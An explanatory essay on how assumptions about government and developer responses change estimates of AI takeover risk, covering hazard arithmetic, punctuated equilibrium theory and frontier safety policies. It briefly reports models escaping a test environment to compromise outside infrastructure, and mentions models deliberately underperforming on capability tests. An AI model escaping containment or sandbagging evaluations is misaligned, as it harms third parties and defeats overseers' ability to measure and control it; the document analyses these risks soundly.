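# How assumptions about policy response change estimates of AI catastrophe

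## What a policy response function is, and the example used throughout

Researchers, forecasters and AI developers publish estimates of the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, which most of them define as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. These estimates depend on technical questions, such as how fast AI systems become more capable and how reliably developers can make them pursue the intended goals. They also depend on how people respond as the danger grows, for example whether governments pass laws and whether developers hold back a model or spend more on safeguards. Any estimate therefore includes an assumption about how strong these responses will be and when they will come, even if the assumption is that nobody will respond.

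A policy response function is that view written as a rule. It gives the strength of regulation or developer caution as a function of a signal, such as measured capability, estimated danger or the number of incidents so far. The choice of rule can change an estimate a lot. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an example. It covers the period between the first AI that fully automates coding and an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period is 75 percent if companies go at full speed, and about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Both numbers are illustrative, and the group describes itself as highly uncertain, but they are based on the same picture of the technology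 and differ in the policy response.

Climate modellers ran into the same problem earlier, because most climate projections take the future path of emissions as given. *How to model society's response to climate change* (Moore, 2022) describes a simulation in which public opinion, the cost of clean technology and the responsiveness of political institutions drive climate policy. Without any policy, the world warms by 3.9°C by 2100. The most common cluster, 48 percent of 100,000 simulated futures, ends at 2.3°C. *Linking models of human behaviour and climate alters projected climate change* (Beckage et al., 2018) joins a climate model to a model of how people react to extreme heat. The climate model alone gave 4.9°C of warming by 2100, while the joined models gave 3.4 to 6.2°C across 766,656 runs. That 2.8-degree spread from behaviour was nearly as wide as the 3.5-degree spread from varying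 the physics, and the mathematical form of people's reaction was among the largest influences on the result.

These climate figures give little direct information about AI. Climate modellers can check the physical half of their models against long temperature records, but Moore reports that the worldwide data needed to calibrate the social half do not exist. For AI catastrophe, both halves rest mostly on judgment.

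### The parts of a response function

The signal is whatever regulators or developers watch. IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes a rule with a fairly concrete signal, the extent to which AI systems carry out particular kinds of AI research on their own. Regulators would first specify which of these activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would then have an incentive to move resources from that activity into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer.

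IFP's threshold is an example of a trigger, the signal level at which a response begins. For a response that builds up smoothly, the trigger is the level at which it reaches half strength.

The shape of the function describes how the strength of the response varies with the signal. A step response is zero below the trigger and at full strength above it. A linear response rises in proportion to the signal, usually up to a cap. A saturating response rises smoothly and levels off at a maximum. In practice, if-then commitments closely resemble step responses. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, once a model reaches a stated capability.

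Laws and safeguards take time to work. The lag is the time between the signal reaching the trigger and the response taking effect. The margin is the time from then until the risky period ends.

The maximum effect, E, is the share of the danger that a full response removes. With E = 0.9, a tenth of the danger remains however hard the government or the developer tries. E can also be negative, meaning that the response increases the danger. Some of the runs by Beckage and colleagues ended hotter than the climate model alone, mostly where people felt able to change their behaviour but social norms did not favour cutting emissions.

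The last part, persistence, is what happens after the response has begun. A response may fade as attention moves on. It may be a ratchet, which can tighten but does not loosen. It may also show hysteresis, switching off at a different signal level from the one that switched it on. Persistence made a large difference in the climate study. Short-lived adjustments such as turning down the heating led to warming of 4.8 to 5.0°C, almost the same as no reaction, while lasting changes such as insulation or regulation produced the full range from 3.4 to 6.2°C.

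### Hazard, cumulative hazard and probability

To attach a response to a risk estimate one needs a measure of danger at each moment. The usual choice is the hazard: the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, applies this measure to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The cumulative hazard, H, is the total of the hazard over a period. If the hazard stays at 1 percent a month, H reaches 0.12 after twelve months, and the probability of catastrophe within that year is

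P = 1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 11 percent.

The exponential comes from multiplying chances of survival. If we divide the year into many short intervals, the chance of surviving each one is 1 minus the hazard times the interval's length. The chance of surviving all of them is the product of these chances, which approaches e^(−H) as the intervals shrink. Adding the monthly chances instead gives 12 percent, which is slightly too high because it counts catastrophes in months that follow an earlier catastrophe. The difference is small at low hazards, but at 20 percent a month the sum over a year is 2.4, which cannot be a probability, while the formula gives 91 percent. A hazard can exceed 1 a month because it is a rate.

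Inverting the formula gives H = −ln(1 − P). A 50 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 2, about 0.693, and a 75 percent chance to ln 4, about 1.386. Responses are easier to reason about in terms of H, because a response that removes a given share of the hazard at every point in time removes the same share of H. The probability does not fall by the same share, so halving the hazard behind a 50 percent risk lowers the risk to 29 percent, not 25 percent.

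### Lowering the danger or slowing the climb

A response can change how dangerous a given level of capability is, or how fast capability rises. Better methods for aligning models, closer monitoring and tighter security reduce the danger at a given level. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), for instance, one year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by about 0.36. A pause in development, or a limit on the computing power used for research, slows the rise in capability.

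How much slowing down helps depends on where the danger comes from. State hazard accrues each month that a model of a given capability exists, since a model that might act against its developers has more chances to do so the longer it runs. Transition hazard accrues with each unit of capability gained, because every advance produces a system whose properties nobody yet knows. As Gan points out, slower development spreads the same gains over more months. This adds state hazard but leaves transition hazard unchanged. During a full pause, only state hazard accrues.

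Slowing down therefore reduces the total only through what people do with the extra time. In Gan's calibrated scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.018 to cumulative hazard during the pause but takes about 0.89 off the later months, because safety research continues in the meantime. Most of that benefit depends on the assumed productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan chose the value so that the pause would reproduce the AI Futures Project's 40 percent.

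*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that if all danger is state hazard and policy plays no part, speeding up technology across the board can lower total risk but never raise it, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level. When the paper adds policy, it lowers the hazard at each level of technology. In the main model, the hazard grows exponentially until safety becomes worth paying for, and eventually falls afterwards. The response function comes from the choices of an optimising planner, whereas most AI risk estimates assume a response. Real governments may choose differently from the planner.

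### The worked example

The following example has figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy. They are illustrative and estimate nothing about AI.

Suppose the hazard doubles at regular intervals until the risky period ends. Let x be the current hazard as a share of its final value, so that x is 1/4 two doublings before the end, 1/2 one doubling before the end, and 1 at the end. Let R(x) be the strength of the response, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The response immediately removes a share E·R(x) of the hazard. The cumulative hazard then follows in four steps.

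1. With steady growth at rate g, x rises in a short time dt by dx = g·x·dt. The time spent in a thin slice of width dx is therefore dx/(g·x).
2. The hazard in that slice is x times the final hazard. Multiplying by the time spent there gives (final hazard)·x·dx/(g·x), and the x cancels. Each slice contributes (final hazard/g)·dx, whether it comes early or late.
3. Adding the slices from x = 0 to x = 1 gives the cumulative hazard with no response, H0 = final hazard/g.
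4. With a response, each slice keeps only the share 1 − E·R(x) of its hazard. Adding them up again gives

H = H0 × ∫₀¹ [1 − E·R(x)] dx.

Equal steps in x thus carry equal cumulative hazard. The hazard is lower when x is small, but x also takes longer to grow by a given amount, and with exponential growth these two effects cancel exactly. Half of the cumulative hazard falls in the last doubling, a quarter in the doubling before it, and the remaining quarter in all the time before that. Starting the sum at x = 0 treats the growth as having gone on forever, but starting it six doublings before the end would drop less than 2 percent of the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly add up hazard over levels of technology instead of over years.

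The formula no longer contains the doubling time. If the total hazard is ln 2, the probability of catastrophe is 50 percent whether the hazard doubles every six months and ends at about 0.08 a month, or doubles every twelve months and ends at about 0.04. The natural unit for the margin is therefore the hazard doubling.

The baseline case sets H0 = ln 2, which means a 50 percent chance of catastrophe with no response. The maximum effect is E = 0.9, the trigger sits at x = 1/4, and the lag is zero, so the margin is two doublings. The response is a step that stays on until the end. Below the trigger all of the hazard gets through, which contributes 0.25 to the integral. Above it a tenth gets through, which contributes 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. So

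H = 0.693 × 0.325 = 0.225, and P = 1 − e^(−0.225) = 20.2 percent.

The response lowers the risk from 50 percent to about 20 percent. Of the remaining cumulative hazard of 0.225, 0.173 accrues before the response begins, so even a perfect response (E = 1) would leave a risk of 15.9 percent. At this trigger, raising E from 0.9 to 1 lowers the risk by about four percentage points.

The 50 percent starting point is arbitrary, and published views differ widely. Gan compares the AI Futures Project's 75 percent with the forecasting group Samotsvety's 25 percent for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and with medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. The table applies the baseline response to a range of starting risks. All of its figures are illustrative calculations.

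| Risk with no response | Risk with the baseline response | Fall in percentage points | Risk with response ÷ risk without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 36.3% | 38.7 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 20.2% | 29.8 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 8.9% | 16.1 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 3.4% | 6.6 | 0.34 |
| 5% | 1.7% | 3.3 | 0.33 |

In every row, the response reduces the cumulative hazard to 0.325 of its no-response value. For small risks P is almost equal to H, so the ratio in the last column approaches 0.325. A lower starting risk therefore greatly reduces the difference in percentage points but only slightly reduces the ratio. If someone puts the no-response risk at 5 percent, no assumed response can lower their estimate by more than five points, though it may still cut the estimate by two thirds.

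The survey medians may not belong in the first column, because a researcher who answers 5 percent may already have counted on governments to step in. An answer of 20 percent could come from someone who expects a 50 percent danger and a strong response, or from someone who expects a 20 percent danger and no response.

### What the example leaves out

The policy response in the example lowers the danger but does not change the speed of AI development. A pause would change the time spent at each level of x, so the terms in the second step would no longer cancel.

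The steady doubling is also an assumption, and it makes a late trigger look more effective. On the full-speed path in Gan's scenario, the hazard doubles faster and faster. It rises from 0.0047 to 0.049 a month over the first 13 months, about 3.4 doublings, and then to 1.20 a month over the last five, another 4.6 doublings. The functions behind that path imply that about 47 percent of the cumulative hazard has accrued by the time the hazard reaches a quarter of its final value, against 25 percent in the example. With a 50 percent starting risk, the same step response at the same trigger would leave a risk of about 30 percent instead of 20 percent.

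The example also assumes that the danger stops when the risky period ends. Gan's baseline makes the same simplification, on the grounds that a highly capable AI still under human control could help align its successors. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), which weighs economic growth after an AI takeover against the risk of extinction, includes cases where extinction comes long after the takeover, either from a risk that has been building in the background or once a misaligned AI acquires a new capability. This later risk can be much larger than all the risk before it. Suppose the hazard had a six-month doubling time and then stayed at its final level for ten more years with the baseline response in force. The tenth of the hazard that remains under that response, about 0.008 a month, would add 0.96 to H and raise the risk from 20 percent to about 70.

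The example has only one developer. Hazards from separate sources add, so three companies that each ran a hazard of 1 percent a month would produce a 30 percent risk over a year, compared with 11 percent for one company. Competition can also change how each company behaves. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Policy in such a market works partly by changing the incentive to race, and the example has no term for that effect.

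The response in the example follows a single signal that tracks the hazard perfectly. Nobody can observe the hazard of an AI catastrophe, so a real regulator would have to rely on capability tests or assessors' judgment. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to see their systems as safe. It also notes that a company could make its models deliberately underperform in tests of their ability to do AI research, although it thinks auditors could probably catch this. If the signal were half of the true hazard, a trigger set at 1/4 would not go off until x reached 1/2, and the risk in the baseline case would be 31.7 percent.

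## Step-like change in government policy

The baseline of the worked example uses a step response, which is much like the pattern of policy change that punctuated equilibrium theory describes in political science. The theory holds that public policy barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal in a short time. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set it out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) and extended it in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). They borrowed the name from evolutionary biology, where it describes a similar pattern in how species change.

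### Why policy stands still and then jumps

A government faces far more problems than its leaders can attend to at once, so most stay with the officials, legislative committees and interest groups that handle them day to day. Baumgartner and Jones call such an arrangement a policy monopoly when the group controls both the decisions on an issue and the accepted way of thinking about it. Civilian nuclear power in the United States was a policy monopoly in the 1950s, when most people associated it with cheap energy and technical progress. The monopoly broke up after critics redefined nuclear power as a safety issue and took it to the courts, other committees and state regulators.

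Even when an issue gets attention, acting on it takes effort. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) treats this effort as a kind of friction. Officials have to notice that they face a decision, gather information, reach agreement and carry it out. In the United States, reaching agreement is usually the hardest step, because a law normally needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president.

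Decision makers tend to follow one or two indicators and neglect the others, so errors in policy build up until nobody can ignore them, and the correction then has to make up for all of them. Jones and Baumgartner give the example of Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq. Policy makers had plenty of information about problems there but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse came out.

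*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) describes this pattern in Social Security, the American public pension system. Congress amended the program substantially in 1939, then made only two very minor changes before 1950, although two presidents urged reform, advisory commissions recommended it, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. The 1950 law raised benefits by 77 percent and greatly widened coverage. Real spending grew 3 percent in the fiscal year before the reform, 25 percent in the next year and 37 percent in the year after that.

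### The friction threshold as a formula

Jones and Baumgartner turned this account into a small simulation. In slightly simplified form, let S be the new pressure for action in a given period, which can be positive or negative. Let G be the gap between problem and policy, meaning the new pressure plus all earlier pressure that the government has not answered. The response is then

R = β·G if G exceeds C in either direction, and

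R = λ·β·S otherwise.

C is the friction threshold. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of new pressure the government responds to even below the threshold, and β scales the response. With λ = 0 and β = 1, the government does nothing until the gap passes C, then closes the whole gap at once. With λ = 1, the government responds to all pressure as it arrives, so no gap builds up.

In the worked example, suppose that pressure on the government rises in proportion to the hazard x, with C = 1/4 and β = 1. When λ = 0, the step comes at x = 1/4, and the risk is the baseline 20.2 percent. If partial measures relieve half of the pressure as it arises (λ = 1/2), the other half accumulates, and the gap does not reach 1/4 until x = 1/2. The risk rises to 31.7 percent if the partial measures are hearings and reporting duties that leave the hazard unchanged. If they remove half of the hazard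 while they last, the risk is 18.8 percent, slightly below the baseline. These figures are also illustrative. Partial measures therefore do harm in this model when they relieve pressure without reducing the hazard. If λ is above 3/4, the step does not come before the risky period ends.

The hazard in the worked example only rises, whereas the simulation's signals average zero, so the pressure can fade before the gap reaches the threshold, as when a problem subsides.

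### The evidence from budgets

Most of the evidence comes from government budgets, because nearly every programme has one and researchers can compare them year by year. Jones and Baumgartner took the spending that the US Congress authorised from 1947 to 2003, adjusted it for inflation and divided it into the federal budget office's standard categories. They then pooled every category's annual percentage changes into one distribution.

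Jones and Baumgartner compared this distribution with the normal distribution, or bell curve. If governments weighed all their information and responded in proportion, their responses would be sums of many separate influences, and such sums approach a bell curve even when the influences themselves do not follow one. They tested this by adding together five random series that were far from bell-shaped and measuring the kurtosis of the sum, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a distribution with a sharper peak and fatter tails. When they weighted the five series equally, the kurtosis was 2.94. When they gave one series 80 percent of the weight, as if officials had fixed on a single indicator, it was 5.65.

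The distribution of budget changes has a sharp peak and fat tails, with more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and many more very large ones than a bell curve would predict. Other researchers have found similar distributions in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) extended the comparison to several Western countries. The pattern also appears under authoritarian rule. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil* (Rey, Epp and Baumgartner, 2015) found that kurtosis, a measure of how fat the tails are, fell only modestly when Brazil moved from authoritarian rule to democracy.

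If friction causes the fat tails, they should be fatter where decisions are harder to make. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen tested this on 15 American data sets totalling 305,486 observations, including newspaper coverage, congressional hearings, statutes, executive orders, elections, budgets and stock prices. All 15 had fatter tails than a bell curve, and the tails, as measured by kurtosis, were fatter in institutions where decisions were harder to make.

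*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) repeated the test in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. It followed policy from inputs, such as election results and media coverage, through parliamentary activity to outputs, such as laws and budgets. The Danish series, listed in the *Comparative Friction Models Web Appendix*, include parliamentary questions and laws from 1953 to 2002 and spending from 1971 to 2003. In each country, kurtosis rose from the early stages to the late ones. The comparison within each country is the most useful part of the design because a country's institutions all face the same problems, so differences between them are unlikely to come from the problems themselves.

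### How much of the step the evidence supports

To inform an AI risk estimate, the theory would have to show that policy change is fat-tailed, that danger signals trigger the large changes, and that those changes are large enough to address the problem. The budget studies give good evidence for the first claim but much less for the other two.

Even the use of fat tails as evidence of friction faces statistical objections. The summary of *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes*, a critique of the method, points out that the argument from the bell curve assumes inputs with a constant variance. Survey measures of public opinion vary more in some periods than in others, and such inputs could produce fat tails without any friction. This weakens the inference from a single budget distribution. It weakens the comparison between stages less, because a turbulent period affects both hearings and budgets, although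 they could still react to it differently.

The frequency of very large changes is also uncertain. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen concluded that budget changes follow a power law, in which extremes are especially common, while their other series have thinner tails. Jones later cautioned, with Fatke and Breunig in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (2020), that the plots researchers often use to identify power laws can mislead.

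A smooth response can also produce fat tails. Jones and Baumgartner cubed normally distributed signals, which gives almost no response to weak signals and a very strong one to strong signals, and the output had a kurtosis of 36. The budget data therefore support a response that is weak for small signals and disproportionately strong for large ones, and a step is only the simplest function with that property.

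The timing of large changes is harder still to explain. Jones and Baumgartner write that big adjustments may or may not coincide with events outside government. Their colleagues compare these adjustments to earthquakes, whose size reflects pressure built up over years and does not require a sudden increase just beforehand. On this view, a small incident could set off a large reform after years of neglect, and a serious one could pass with little response. The Social Security reform fits this account, since the reasons for it had existed throughout the 1940s.

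Critics object that researchers can identify a punctuation only afterwards, by comparing it with the rest of the distribution, and attempts to predict punctuations have had little success. *Explaining Punctuations* tested whether they are more common in a president's first budget year and found practically no difference. Across 3,581 budget changes, punctuations made up 10.12 percent of those in first budget years and 10.04 percent of those in later years.

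Defenders of the theory reply that seismologists cannot predict individual earthquakes either but know a lot about their distribution. In *From There to Here* (2012), Jones and Baumgartner add that a theory should be judged mainly by how much further research it stimulates. That is a reasonable defence of a research programme, but it helps less with estimating the risk from AI. The estimate depends on whether the step comes before or after most of the hazard has accrued, and a distribution of changes over fifty years does not show this.

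Researchers have barely tested whether the large changes are large enough for the problems they address. Budget studies compare a programme's budget with the previous year's, so a programme can double and still be far too small. Baumgartner and colleagues explain that nobody has measured the changes against the problem because there is no agreed standard for the severity of social problems, and people often disagree about which conditions are problems at all. In the formula, β = 1 would close the gap completely, but the budget data provide no estimate of β in this sense or of the maximum effect E, which depends on whether the regulation works.

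Most policy changes are small. Jones and Baumgartner put the typical growth of a US federal programme at about 4 percent a year since 1947. They say the older theory of gradual adjustment was right about the many small changes but left out the rare large ones. A model of AI policy should therefore include many minor measures between the large ones.

### Applying the theory to AI

Little published work appears to apply punctuated equilibrium theory to AI policy. Two recent papers with the term in their titles apply it to the technology instead. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, divide AI development since 1943 into five eras separated by rapid transitions. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) uses the term for long periods of steady benchmark performance separated by concentrated advances. If capability rises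 in jumps, governments will have less warning, but neither paper tests how governments respond.

AI regulation is a single policy area with a short history, so the usual statistical test for step-like change would not work well on it yet. The test needs data on many categories of policy over many years, and Baumgartner and colleagues warn that it may fail in a single area, where a few unusual events can dominate the inputs.

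The available evidence on AI legislation loosely fits the theory. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and enacted almost 150. Bills are much easier to introduce than to pass, as the theory assumes. But the enacted laws, which cover subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, could equally be the ordinary small changes in the middle of the distribution.

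It is unclear whether danger signals drive AI policy. The forum post *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* examines more than a decade of news coverage of AI and nuclear energy. It makes an educated guess that new AI rules follow striking technical breakthroughs, together with surges of public attention or the usual pattern of responding to crises. An incident in July 2026 may provide a more direct test. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission's AI Office, so the signal reached a regulator. Three months later, it is too early to tell whether a large change in policy will follow.

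Most of the law also does not specify what would trigger such a change. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, examined the main AI governance frameworks in the United States, the European Union and China. All of them contain ways to revise the rules but do not specify what information would lead to a revision. For example, it is unclear what evidence would make the EU add a system to its list of high-risk uses. Developers' if-then commitments, by contrast, name at least some of their thresholds in advance. Modellers therefore cannot take the trigger from the statute, though Kolt and colleagues do not regard the vagueness as necessarily a defect, since rules that try to foresee every case tend to fail in complex systems.

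Policy can also shift sharply towards less regulation. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a total reversal of the US federal position and growing reluctance to regulate in the EU. An executive order needs only the president's signature, so a president can issue or revoke one much more quickly and easily than Congress can pass or repeal a statute.

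### A step of uncertain date and size

Modellers can reasonably infer from this theory that a government may respond late and all at once. A model should treat both the date and the size of the step as uncertain, and should not make the date depend entirely on the danger.

The last condition makes a large difference in the worked example. Suppose, arbitrarily, that the step has a 10 percent chance of coming in each year, whatever the level of danger, beginning six doublings of the hazard before the end of the risky period. If the hazard doubles every six months, those six doublings take three years, there is a 73 percent chance that no step comes at all, and the overall risk is about 41 percent. If the hazard doubles every twelve months, they take six years and the risk is about 34 percent. A step that always comes at x = 1/4 gives 20.2 percent in both cases. The speed of AI progress cancelled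 out of the original formula, but it matters here because slower doubling gives the government more years to act before the danger reaches a given level.

If the trigger stays at x = 1/4 and the full response is equally likely to remove 90 percent or 30 percent of the hazard, the risk is 20.2 percent in the first case and 41.6 percent in the second, an average of 30.9 percent. Using the average effect of 60 percent gives 31.7 percent, so uncertainty about the size of the response matters much less here than its average size. E is negative if a policy change raises the hazard. If a repeal at x = 1/4 made the hazard a fifth higher than it would have been with no policy, the risk would be 55 percent, compared with 50 percent if the government did nothing.

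## Developers' if-then commitments as step functions

Most AI laws do not specify what would make a government tighten the rules, but several AI developers have published triggers for their own response in frontier safety policies. These policies describe how a company will test its most capable models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm and needs new safeguards. At the end of 2025, nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development.

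### From threshold to pause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a high-level goal.

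Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for deeper checks, such as attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. If the group finds that the model has reached the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

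In the terms of the worked example, the test results are the signal, the threshold is the trigger, and the safeguards determine E. The promise to halt addresses the lag. Suppose the safeguards take as long to build as the hazard takes to double. If the developer keeps scaling up in the meantime, the response starts at x = 1/2 instead of 1/4, and the risk is 31.7 percent. If it stops at x = 1/4 until the safeguards are ready, and all the danger is transition hazard, the risk stays at the baseline 20.2 percent. If all the danger is state hazard, the unprotected model keeps adding to it throughout the pause, and the risk is 29.2 percent. (These figures and the others computed from the worked example below are illustrative.) A pause in training therefore reduces the risk much more if the developer also restricts the use of the model it already has.

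### How real commitments differ from a clean step

Some developers set a buffer below the threshold. Google DeepMind, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets alert thresholds designed to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. A buffer moves the trigger to a lower x. If the alert triggered the full response at x = 1/8, one doubling early, the risk would fall from 20.2 to 13.7 percent. But an alert at Google DeepMind starts an assessment and a response plan, and if the model still looks far from the critical level, the plan may consist of updating the alert threshold. Buffers are also hard to measure. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer it had promised. Its techniques could not confidently predict how far a model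 was from a threshold.

Developers also turn on safeguards as a precaution when they cannot show that a model is below a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. In such cases the response begins when the highest plausible estimate of capability, rather than the best estimate, reaches the threshold. If tests could place a model only within a factor of two, a developer with a threshold at 1/4 would act at a measured 1/8. The protection this gives depends on the measurement error, which a later section covers.

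Most policies have several levels, so the response increases in several steps. OpenAI's policy has High and Critical levels. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels below its Critical Capability Levels, with proportionately lighter safeguards. If the response has half strength from x = 1/8 and full strength from x = 1/4, the risk is 17.0 percent, about midway between the risks with a single full-strength step at 1/8 and at 1/4. The lower step is useful only if there is time between reaching the two levels. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it designated its first Critical model about seven months later, on September 1.

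Other clauses let a company relax its safeguards because of what competitors have released. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's version is looser. When it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Clauses like these lower the step without moving the trigger. If E fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the risk in the worked example would be 35.2 percent.

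Finally, the company can rewrite the threshold. All twelve policies that METR compared provide for updates. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Even a clarification can change when a threshold is met. One threshold in the February version was AI that could compress two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic explained in April that it meant the pace of progress. Researchers could become twice as productive without progress going twice as fast, so the productivity reading would probably have triggered the response earlier.

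If a company has an even chance of raising its trigger from 1/4 to 1/2 when a model reaches 1/4, the risk is 25.9 percent. If it always raises the trigger when a model gets close, it never responds and the risk is 50 percent. Revisions can also tighten a policy, as Google DeepMind's new levels did, so a modeller should let the trigger move up or down.

### Anthropic's condition on its competitors

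Until 2026, Anthropic's commitment was close to a step function. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced that commitment. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

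The promises to delay are now in an appendix on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons or AI. The last row of the table describes the case that the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
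| Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at a cost Anthropic could match, but it does not necessarily promise a delay.

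The company's main reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The research organisation GovAI discusses a second reason in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring a threshold crossed could bring very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Making these consequences depend on what competitors do, instead of on the declaration, may lead the company to be more honest about crossing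 a threshold, but it weakens the response when one is crossed.

When Anthropic goes ahead, it still has to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. If it justifies continuing largely on the grounds that other developers' systems already impose much of the risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. These rules make it harder to continue without much thought, but they do not require the company to stop.

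Critics consider the change large. A participant in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the old text had clearly described the policy as unconditional, and that if the promise depended on others, the text could have stated this from the start. In October 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reported a similar complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's proposals for AI legislation. Chief executive Dario Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions that Anthropic had made to its own disadvantage, including delaying its model Mythos.

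Anthropic delayed again in November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company put off initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted this. He also said that leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If so, Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and the first row of the table would rarely apply. The company delayed anyway, and since April its policy has stated explicitly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. A model based only on the written commitments would have missed this delay, although six weeks is only about a quarter of the doubling time if the hazard doubles every six months.

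### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

Astra, which OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra, was the first model the company designated Critical. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training and testing. OpenAI therefore first responded within days of the test results, before any formal finding.

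According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra because it met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring increased the computing power needed for the activity it covered by roughly 20 percent.

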